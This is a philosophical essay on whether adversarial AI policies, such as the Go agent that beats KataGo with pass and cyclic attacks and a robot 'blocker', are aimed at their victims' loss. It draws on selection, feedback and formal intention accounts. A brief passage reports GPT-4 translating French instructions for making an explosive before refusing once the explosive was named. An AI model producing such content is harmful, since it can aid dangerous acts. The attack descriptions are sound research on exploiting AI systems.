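On a functional account of targeting, a process can be directed at another agent's loss regardless of what it represents. Its history can be enough, and so can the way it responds to change. The raiding adversary can't respond when raids stop hurting its victim, but it has the right kind of history, since it raids because raids once lowered the victim's score. A falling tree can injure a hiker without being aimed at anyone, so causing a loss is not enough by itself.

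Functional accounts of targeting come from philosophy of biology, early work on self-guiding machines and recent AI research. They disagree about which part of an adversarial attack is aimed at the victim. It could be the frozen policy of a robot adversary, the Go adversary that searches as it plays, the training process that produced them, or the researchers who chose the reward.

### What a thing was selected for

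A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Selection accounts generalise from cases like this, holding that a thing is for whatever effect explains why it is there. The philosopher Karen Neander defends a version for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Neander (1991) also argues that biology needs a notion of what a trait is supposed to do, and that this notion has to refer to history.

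Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that definitions of function that leave out history can't properly account for things that are unable to perform their function. A malformed heart that can't pump is still for pumping, which is why we call it defective. Similarly, the fallen blocker usually loses to a retrained runner, but on a historical account it is still for winning, because its wins against the original runner explain why it has the weights it does.

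Millikan (2021) compares proper functions with the functions that the philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1975. A Cummins function is roughly what a part contributes to some capacity of a larger system, whatever the part's origin. The blocker's bent leg has such a function if it helps make the runner fall, but a patch of ice on the floor could have the same one. Cummins functions help explain how an attack works, but they are too broad to account for targeting, because the ice isn't aimed at anyone.

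Neander's definition covers only natural selection, so applying it to an adversary means extending it to training. The extension seems reasonable, since reinforcement learning also keeps a way of moving because of what it led to. The experiments also included selection in a more literal sense. In the robot experiments, the researchers trained five adversaries per victim and used the best, and Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests with the strongest saved version of each Go adversary.

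On this account, the frozen robot policy and the Go adversary both have the function of beating their victims, whether or not they search during play. The training set-up also has a function, which is to produce policies that win. Its learning algorithm, PPO, exists to raise whatever reward it is given, but someone combined it with a frozen runner and a reward for stopping that runner for that purpose.

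The researchers select the policy, and Wang and colleagues wanted one that exploits a specific weakness in its opponent. If a more efficient training method had simply produced a better player than KataGo, they would have hesitated to call it an attack.

A selection account also separates an attack's purpose from its by-products. The pass-adversary's average winning margin against KataGo kept growing after its win rate was close to 100%, although the attack didn't explicitly optimise the margin and standard Go gives no credit for a bigger win. The larger margins therefore seem to be a by-product, like the sound of the heart, and not the reason training kept the moves that produced them.

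### Correcting errors on the way to a goal

An older account, given by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), ignores an object's history and internal structure and considers only how the object responds to events around it. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device had to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it.

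Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They call it teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, where signals from the goal correct the object's course according to how far it still is from the goal.

A torpedo that steers towards its target meets both definitions. A clock meets neither, because its movement is orderly but doesn't lead to any particular final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, because it can fire at random, even though someone may use it for a purpose.

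A snake striking at a frog is harder to classify. The snake strikes too fast to correct its course using anything it sees after the strike begins. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat such a strike as purposeful behavior without feedback, though they also write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. One way to reconcile the two statements is to say that signals from the frog direct the strike but arrive before it begins.

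The frozen robot policy receives the positions of both bodies at every time step, so it could correct its course as the runner moves. But a blocker trained by the original method did almost as well when Bui and colleagues hid the runner from it, which makes it more like the snake in mid-strike, following a course that training had already set. The kneeling sumo robot probably does correct its posture as it plays, but it does so to keep its own balance.

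The Go adversary with search fits the feedback account much better. It searches from the current board before each move, so an unexpected reply from KataGo can change its plan. Because it forecasts KataGo's replies, its behavior is also what Rosenblueth and colleagues call predictive. Their example is a cat that runs towards where a mouse is going to be.

Training also corrects errors, but over many contests instead of within one. A policy that loses gets low reward, and the algorithm changes it. Wang and colleagues added a second, slower loop of corrections. Once the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they replaced the victim with a stronger version. When a defence stopped the pass attack completely, they started a new attack.

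The feedback account therefore fits the searching adversary, the training process and the researchers better than it fits the frozen robot. It is vague about what each of them is aimed at, because it counts as a goal any final condition that an observer may reasonably read into the behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit this vagueness but defend the concept as useful. Under their definition, an observer could equally well say that the Go adversary is heading for its own victory or for KataGo's defeat.

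### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

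$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, for instance over repeated trials. An experimenter who moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, can't expect it to adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that take effect before an agent settles on its policy from later changes.

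Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. They compare the policy to a thermostat connected to a heater that has started to cool the room. The thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Humans are their clearest example of agents, so the researchers who set up the training also qualify.

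The Go adversary with search is an intermediate case. If its search used another victim's network, it would predict different replies and choose different moves. But the adversary's own value network would not change, and the search can adapt only to changes reflected in the programs it runs. When the adversary played Leela Zero, for example, its search still predicted KataGo's moves.

The definition can also give different results for a system and its parts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high rating from the critic, so neither has the reward as its objective. But if actions start to have different effects, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choices follow. Together, they are therefore directed at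 influencing the reward. Training a robot adversary with PPO usually involves a similar division between a value function and a policy, so the training process as a whole could be directed at winning even if neither part is.

### Four tests

We can compare the accounts by changing one thing at a time. We could repair the victim's flaw, replace the victim, reverse the adversary's reward, or change the victim's utility while keeping its behavior the same. The first two rows of the table draw on experiments, and the other two follow mainly from how the programs work.

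| Change | Frozen robot policy | Go adversary with search | Training process | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the victim's flaw | Keeps its old method and usually loses | May vary its moves but usually loses | Can find another way to win if run again | Can launch a new attack |
| Replace the victim | Stays the same | Adapts in part, if it can consult the new victim's network | Learns to beat the new victim | Can adapt the attack by hand |
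| Reverse the reward | Stays the same | Stays the same | Learns to lose | Would notice and change it back |
| Change only what the victim wants | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless the victim's reward is in the objective | May change their plans, if they find out |

The retraining results are the best evidence that the training process adapts and the fixed policy doesn't. After KataGo's developers included cyclic positions in its training, the original cyclic-adversary won none of 50 games against a new network at 32 visits, whereas a further-trained version won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In the robot experiments, new training similarly produced blockers that tripped the runner instead of confusing it. However, the training process could adapt only because the researchers noticed that the attack had failed and ran the process again.

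Testing a fixed policy against a different victim shows how closely it fits the one it trained against. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the strongest KataGo network and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. At every amount of search they tested, each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, so the one trained against the stronger network did worse against the weaker one.

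A person can sometimes adapt to a new victim without further machine training. A Go expert on the team studied the cyclic adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that others ran on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, although the network that discovered the attack rarely beat Leela Zero.

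The researchers want an adversary that wins and choose the reward to get one, but the training process optimizes whatever reward it is given. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a learner with the sign of its reward reversed settles on scissors, its worst move under the original reward. It adapts to the new reward as readily as it did to the old one, whereas the researchers would treat the reversal as a mistake in their code.

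In the last test, when the adversary's objective contains only its own reward, only the researchers might respond to a change in what the victim wants. Wang and colleagues cared about the standard by which KataGo lost, as their reply in the dispute over the passing rules showed. If they had learned that KataGo's developers trained it to lose, they would presumably have stopped describing those games as a failure. But the loss was mainly a means of finding weaknesses.

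### Attackers that nobody trained

A good account of targeting should be able to exclude an attacker that wins by accident. Wang and colleagues tested four simple programs against KataGo, none of which involved any learning:

- Random plays any legal move, with equal probability.
- Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can.
- Spiral plays in the same area, but goes around it counterclockwise in a fixed order.
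- Mirror copies the opponent's last move on the other side of a diagonal.

The early KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to both Random and Edge. The strongest network did much better, but without search it still lost 45% of its games as black to Edge. None of the four programs worked well once KataGo examined at least four positions per move. In the robot contests, random opponents almost never won except in the penalty shootout.

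In these games, KataGo lost to random legal moves that no training process had selected. Under the match rules, these losses counted just as much as its losses to the pass-adversary. The random moves were not chosen for beating KataGo, and the policy that produced them doesn't correct its course and would stay the same if its effects changed. On all three accounts, therefore, the random moves caused losses without targeting them.

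The controls are imperfect, however. Wang and colleagues designed the simple programs after seeing how their trained adversary played, so Edge is partly based on an attack that training had already found. All four programs also pass when KataGo has passed and a second pass would win the game. This rule depends on the score, and the researchers included it because it wins. Even Random therefore has a small, deliberately chosen ending, although its other moves are unselected.

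This ending probably mattered, since the simple attacks mostly stopped working once Wang and colleagues restricted KataGo's passing. Against the strongest network, the wins also usually depended on the extra points White gets for moving second. A better control would pass at random too, or have a separate procedure end every game.

The accounts give different results for Random and the frozen blocker. Neither would adapt if its movements had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes both unless we also count the process that created the blocker. A selection account distinguishes them, since training kept the blocker's pose because it won contests, while Random's moves have no such history.

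That makes the selection account the natural choice for someone who thinks the fallen blocker itself is aimed at the runner. But on this account, whether a policy is aimed at anything can depend on its history alone. If a random number generator happened to produce a file with exactly the same weights as the blocker, the copy would lie down in the same way and win just as often, but it wouldn't be aimed at anything because it was never selected.

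Critics of selection accounts see such cases as a reason to look only at what a thing can do now. A defender can answer that we have the same intuition about scratches on a rock that happen to spell a warning. The scratches may be useful to a hiker, but they aren't there to warn anyone. I find this reply persuasive for explaining where an attack came from, though its origin would matter little to the owner of a robot under attack.

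### "The adversary wins" or "the victim loses"

Under a selection account, it is hard to specify exactly what an adversary is for. In Go, KataGo lost every game that the adversary won, so any change to the adversary's network that made its victory more likely made KataGo's defeat more likely by the same amount. The training history is therefore the same whether we describe it as selecting for the adversary's victory or for KataGo's defeat.

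Philosophers of biology have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its natural surroundings most of them are flies. Because this was also true while the reflex evolved, it isn't obvious whether the reflex is for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things.

One reply is to ask which effect caused the trait or policy to be selected. The heart's sound accompanied its pumping throughout evolution, but animals survived because of the pumping. In the robot contests, the blocker's win and the runner's failure both pass this test. The training code rewarded the blocker according to the blocker's own result, and the blocker won because the runner failed to cross the line.

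This reply works better against the stronger claim that training selected the blocker for making the runner worse off by the runner's own standard. What the runner wanted could affect training only through the runner's movements, so whether failure was bad for the runner had no effect on selection, just as the heart's sound had no effect on survival.

Another reply is to separate the two effects by experiment. Kenton and colleagues have a formal test for whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means. In their example, a mouse moves across ice to get cheese. If the ice made the mouse slip more often than not, it would learn to choose the square opposite the one it wanted to reach. But if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

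The same test would work on the blocker's training in two steps:

1. Change which movements make the runner fail, and train again. If the new blocker learns the new movements, the training process is responding to what makes the runner fail.
2. Pay the blocker by the toss of a coin, whatever happens to the runner, and repeat the change. If training no longer responds, the runner's failure mattered only as a means to reward.

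Ordinary training should respond in the first step but not in the second. It would then be trying to make the runner fail, but only because failure is rewarded. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of response as goal-directed influence. In one of their examples, a recommender system is trained to get clicks, as predicted from data on people's past reactions. Its policy would change if people's opinions responded differently to its recommendations, so it influences opinions in a goal-directed way even though its objective doesn't mention them.

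The proof behind the test assumes that agents always respond optimally and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The policy of a network rewarded by coin toss would drift, so an experimenter would have to compare many training runs. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the agent's real utility, the method will label the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities instead. A model of the blocker that includes the runner's failure but omits the reward would therefore label the runner's failure as the training process's utility.

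The test also cannot separate the adversary's victory from KataGo's defeat in Go. Kenton and colleagues advise that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another, but "the adversary won" rules out "KataGo won". When ties are impossible, the adversary's victory and KataGo's defeat are the same result, so no experiment can change one without the other. It seems best to accept that training selected for this result, however it is described. Whether training also selected for a low payoff to the victim is a separate, open question, because payoffs can vary independently of the result.

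### Whether general-sum training removes the ambiguity

In a general-sum game, an adversary can lower the victim's payoff without raising its own, so the training history can help show whether it learned a behaviour because the behaviour hurts the victim or because it benefits the adversary. In the earlier strategy game, an adversary trained to lower the victim's payoff learns to wreck, even though wrecking also lowers its own payoff. Wrecking persists because it hurts the victim, and the adversary's own success can't explain it.

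The two adversaries described earlier, one rewarded for its own gain and the other for its victim's loss, can end up with identical weights, but their training histories still distinguish them. On a selection account, only the second was selected for lowering the victim's payoff, because the account is based on what produced the reward.

A general-sum game provides this separation only if the adversary's training includes situations where its payoff and the victim's are not directly opposed. If every move that helps the adversary during training also hurts the victim, the earlier ambiguity returns, even if the rules allow other situations. StarCraft offers many chances for separation because it rewards players for collecting resources.

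Separate payoffs also help distinguish a means from a by-product. Suppose building is unavailable in the strategy game, and an adversary trained on its own payoff learns to raid. If raids raise its payoff because they take the victim's resources, taking those resources is a means, and training would adapt if the victim moved them. If the payoff comes instead from exploring enemy territory, the damage is a by-product, and training would produce the same raids even if they did no damage.

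General-sum training therefore resolves the ambiguity between the two players' payoffs when the objective and the training games separate those payoffs, but it doesn't connect the victim's payoff to the victim's utility. The adversary is trained to lower a number in the simulator, and that number may be a poor measure of what the victim wants. If the victim's developers rewarded the wrong thing, an adversary selected to reduce that reward could leave the victim better off by the victim's own standard, and further training would make the adversary better at reducing the reward.

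## The case for requiring a representation of the victim's utility

Since a victim's reward can differ from what it wants, some people would say that nothing is aimed at another agent's loss unless it represents what that agent wants. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To aim at something is to have an internal state that represents it.
2. Another agent's loss is a fall in its utility.
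3. So aiming at another agent's loss requires representing that agent's utility.

If the argument works, the fallen blocker doesn't aim at the runner's loss, however often it makes the runner fall, unless its network represents the runner's utility. Nobody has yet found such a representation there.

### Whether aiming requires representing

The best defence of the first premise is that an aim can concern something that isn't there. A hunter may aim at a deer in the bushes after the deer has gone. His idea of the deer, rather than the deer itself, explains where he points his gun. Similarly, a representation of a future outcome can cause what an agent does now, though the outcome itself can't.

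Beliefs also seem to determine what counts as an aim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, the plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's wish to kill his uncle helped cause the death. But he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

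The main objection is that selection and counterfactual accounts can explain failed aims without representations. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, that artificial life research has produced many machines that pursue a target with no obvious model of it. One example is a cart with two light sensors wired to its wheels so that it turns towards a lamp. If the sensor signal counts as a representation of the lamp, the premise that aims require representations requires very little. If it doesn't, the premise implies that the cart isn't aimed at the lamp, which defenders of functional accounts dispute.

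The premise is therefore more convincing for intentions, which people form from beliefs and plans, than for the broader sense of aiming that also applies to carts and torpedoes.

### Whether a loss is a fall in utility

The pass attack supports the second premise, because whether it harmed KataGo depended on what counted as good for KataGo. But people often try to inflict losses without considering the other person's utility. A chess player can try to capture her opponent's queen without asking whether the opponent minds, because the rules of chess determine what counts as losing a queen, just as the rules of Go determine who lost the game. The premise is true if "loss" means being worse off, but false if it means a result defined by scoring rules. An agent aiming at the second kind of loss needs at most a representation of the score.

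### Aims depend on how their object is described

In Go, the adversary wins exactly when KataGo loses, but it doesn't follow that an agent that aims at winning also aims at its opponent's loss. The same inference fails for beliefs. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright tonight without believing this of the evening star, even though both are Venus. Similarly, a man can want his uncle dead without wanting a particular pedestrian dead, if he doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle.

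The inference fails even if the two outcomes have always gone together. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment with CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end coincided. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin.

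A high jumper who wants the gold medal may have to defeat all her rivals to get it. If the organisers offer a shared gold, a jumper who only wanted gold can accept, but one who wanted her rivals to lose has a reason to refuse. The two might have behaved identically in every earlier competition.

The same point weakens the argument for requiring a utility model. Even if every loss is a fall in utility, an agent can represent the loss without representing it as a fall in utility. A defender can repair the argument by requiring the agent to aim at the loss as something bad for the victim. The conclusion then follows, but it covers only aims such as spite and revenge, where the other's suffering is the point. Without the repair, it is enough to represent the event that is in fact the loss, such as the runner's failure to reach the line. (Someone who accepts the sign-reversal objection could argue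 that the adversary's own value estimate already does this.)

### Formal definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add the agent's probabilities and utility function. An agent intends an action if it has an alternative and no other action has higher expected utility. They identify which effects it intends by asking whether it would still have a reason to act if those effects were guaranteed anyway.

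More exactly, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect the variables $O$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ satisfies

$$EU(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in REF(a)}EU\big(a'\text{ with }O'\text{ fixed as under }a\big),$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. $EU$ is expected utility, and $REF(a)$ is a set of alternatives, such as doing nothing. The agent intends to bring about a particular value of $O$ if, in addition, it considers that value possible and expects no other possible value to be better.

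Ward and colleagues object that an agent could then intend outcomes it can't influence. Take a recommender system that gets utility when people watch, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The system can't make the user fall asleep, but sleep guarantees watching, so the definition implies that the system intends the user to watch in just those cases. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to particular outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes everything that chance decides. An agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome if, for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$,

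$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\big].$$

$Y$ is a set of variables that includes the outcome, and $W$ specifies the settings in which $Y$ keeps the values it would have had under $\pi$. No smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

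### The fallen blocker as an intending agent

Suppose for now that the blocker is an agent in this sense, with a causal model and a utility. In a simplified contest, it either lies down, which always makes the runner fail, or stands, which always lets the runner cross. There are three further variables:

- $F$ is 1 if the runner fails to cross and 0 otherwise.
- $B$, the blocker's win, equals $F$.
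- $R$, the runner's payoff, is $-1$ if the runner fails and 0 if it crosses.

Let the blocker's utility be $U=B$. Lying down gives it 1, and standing gives it 0. To test each outcome, we fix it at the value it has when the blocker lies down, and then let the blocker stand:

- With $F$ fixed at 1, the blocker wins while standing, so $U=1$. Lying down is no longer better, so the blocker intended the runner's failure.
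- With $B$ fixed at 1, $U=1$ again, so the blocker intended to win.
- With $R$ fixed at $-1$, the runner still crosses and the blocker still loses, so $U=0$. Lying down remains better, so the blocker didn't intend the runner's low payoff.

The runner's failure is a means to the blocker's win, and the runner's low payoff is a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its own utility. The runner's payoff lies on a separate branch, so the blocker does not intend to lower it.

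Other objectives give different results:

| Blocker's utility | Runner's failure | Blocker's win | Runner's low payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own win, $B$ | Means | End | Side effect |
| The runner's payoff reversed, $-R$ | Means | Side effect | End |
| Both, $B-R$ | Means | End | End |

The last row requires a separate variable, $B$, for the blocker's win. If the model leaves out $B$ and makes the utility $F-R$, fixing $F$ alone secures both parts of the utility, so the runner's low payoff no longer counts as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem using the example of a student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to.

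The choice of variables matters in the first row too. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a trolley onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it before it kills five others. The agent intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but it intends his death if one variable covers both. Similarly, a model with one variable for "the runner fails and is worse off" makes the runner's loss a means to the adversary's goal. Separate variables seem better here, because runners that move identically can want different things.

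In the real contests, the ordinary blocker also wins 47% of the time. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the blocker doesn't intend the runner's failure if the runner would have failed however the blocker played.

These definitions partly support the representational argument. If the causal model contains the agent's own beliefs, an agent with no variable for the victim's payoff can't intend to lower that payoff. But it can still intend the victim's defeat, which requires only its own utility function.

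The blocker may have no such beliefs, and nobody has extracted a causal model from its network. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test of whether a system changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed. A tester could apply this test by starting contests with the runner already unable to move. A blocker that plays almost as well without seeing the runner would probably lie down as usual, and the test would give no evidence that it intends the runner's failure.

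Behavioral tests can also leave unclear which description of a system's behavior is correct. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and claimed to already know how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or naming it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

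### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has aims to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well. He calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. On his view, there is no hidden fact to find about whether the system really has aims, and no sharp line between acting as if it has them and having them.

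Virgo and colleagues build on work that tries to make Dennett's idea precise. They treat an agent and its environment as two connected machines. An observer chooses a "good set" of states and interprets the agent as trying to keep the whole system within that set. The machines' behavior is a physical fact, but another observer might choose a different good set.

For the blocker, the good set might contain all the states in which the runner hasn't crossed the line. An observer could describe these as states in which the blocker is succeeding or as states in which the runner is failing, and both descriptions fit the blocker's movements equally well. A supporter of the intentional stance can accept this and deny that there is any further fact about which description is correct.

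The stance still has testable consequences. If the blocker wants to stop the runner, we should expect it to get up when the runner starts to pass it. But against a runner that can't see it, the blocker stays down and loses about 99% of the time. We can predict its behavior better from how it was trained than from a supposed desire to stop the runner. Attributing a desire to win works better for the Go adversary, which responds to KataGo's unexpected moves, although that adversary plays badly against engines that don't play like KataGo.

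A defender of the representational argument can object that two programs might make the same moves for different reasons. One could look up its moves in a table, while the other works out what would be bad for its opponent. Dennett's supporters can answer that the programs would behave differently in situations the table doesn't cover. Since no real table covers everything, this answer is convincing for practical purposes. But someone who thinks aims are internal states will want to know what distinguishes the programs before those situations arise.

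### Theorems about agents and models

Another way to defend the representational argument is to prove that any successful agent must contain a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a study of language models that simulate environments for other agents, cites a 2025 theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. Such theorems might seem to imply that a successful adversary must have a model of its victim.

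The oldest of them is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator whose actions, together with the state of a system, determine an outcome. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible. A successful regulator may take different actions in the same state only if they all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise shifting some probability from one action to another would make the outcomes more predictable. It could therefore use a single action for each state without increasing the entropy. So the simplest optimal regulator is a function from the system's states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

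This is a very weak sense of "model", because even a regulator that does the same thing in every state qualifies. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the definition covers even systems that don't use an internal model. Conant and Ashby themselves note that some optimal regulators aren't models, although these are unnecessarily complex.

Low entropy is also the wrong measure of success for an adversary, because always losing is as predictable as always winning. If we count only whether the blocker wins, an 86% win rate gives an entropy of about 0.58 bits. The 1% win rate against the masked runner gives about 0.08 bits, so by this measure the blocker regulates the contest better when it nearly always loses.

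The version by Virgo and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But they acknowledge that the beliefs may be trivial, and the observer still decides what counts as success.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more demanding result about an agent with a fixed utility that must do nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain, like a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment. For almost all such decision problems, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

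An adversary that fails against new opponents doesn't meet these conditions. Against a retrained runner, the original blocker's win rate was more than 70 percentage points below that of newly trained blockers. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. An adversary wins by changing what its victim does, so the proof doesn't cover it, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases.

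An adversary that coped with every change in its opponents' goals might have to represent how those goals affect behavior. That would be a reason to model what a victim wants, but only as a way of predicting its moves. Even a perfectly robust adversary would need to model only what affects its own utility, and the victim's payoff does not affect that utility if the adversary is rewarded only for winning.

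The theorem that *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of up to $n$ steps. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. One can then recover the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

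$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an optimal agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Its choice reveals which is more likely to succeed, and many such choices reveal the probabilities. Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action need no such model.

Freezing the victim helps satisfy one of these conditions, because it keeps the rules of the adversary's one-player problem the same. But the adversaries have only one goal, to win, and can't take instructions to pursue another. The robots' positions also vary continuously, and some victims have a hidden memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to partly hidden environments, but an adversary with one goal still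 wouldn't be a general agent.

If an adversary did satisfy the theorem's conditions, its policy would encode the transition probabilities of its one-player problem, and therefore a model of how the victim responds. The victim's reward isn't part of that problem, so the theorem wouldn't require the adversary to represent it.

An adversary that doesn't meet the conditions may still have a model, and the Go adversary does model KataGo's behavior. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens, Abel and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. However, they prove only that a policy encodes a model and make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan.

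### What a utility model would add

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a complete causal model can find the best policy for any utility function over the variables in the model, without new data. If that function is the victim's utility with the sign reversed, the same calculation finds the most harmful policy. Without the victim's utility, the agent could predict the effects of its actions but not identify which are bad for the victim.

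A model of the victim's utility would help an adversary find new ways to harm that victim. Training can also find new attacks, but only ones that earn reward, and only after many more contests. If the runner also valued keeping its legs undamaged, an adversary that knew this could attack the runner's legs even in a contest the adversary had already lost.

An adversary that represents the victim's utility could also change its policy when the victim's wants change. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock but starts wanting to lose. An adversary that wanted to do harm and learned of the change could switch from paper to scissors, though this would lower its own score. If the victim kept playing rock, the adversary would need to learn of the change from something other than the victim's moves.

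The difference is largest for losses that don't affect the score. A Go player with a train to catch may be worse off after a long game, even if she wins. To train an adversary to exploit this, someone would have to add delay to its reward. An agent that understood what she wanted could work out for itself that playing slowly would hurt her. A considerate opponent could use the same knowledge to play faster, so a model of someone's utility is not enough to make an agent try to reduce it.

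Unlike the trained adversary, the Go expert who learned the cyclic attack by hand also understands that capturing the ring of stones will make KataGo lose, and he can choose his moves for that reason. He can try the attack on a different engine, explain it to someone else, or decide not to use it.

A player trying to beat KataGo doesn't need a model of its utility, and he may well believe that it has none. It would be strange to conclude that he isn't trying to make KataGo lose, since his aim is a loss under the rules of Go. If he were playing a person he wanted to humiliate, her feelings would matter to his aim, and he would have less reason to continue if he learned that she didn't mind losing.
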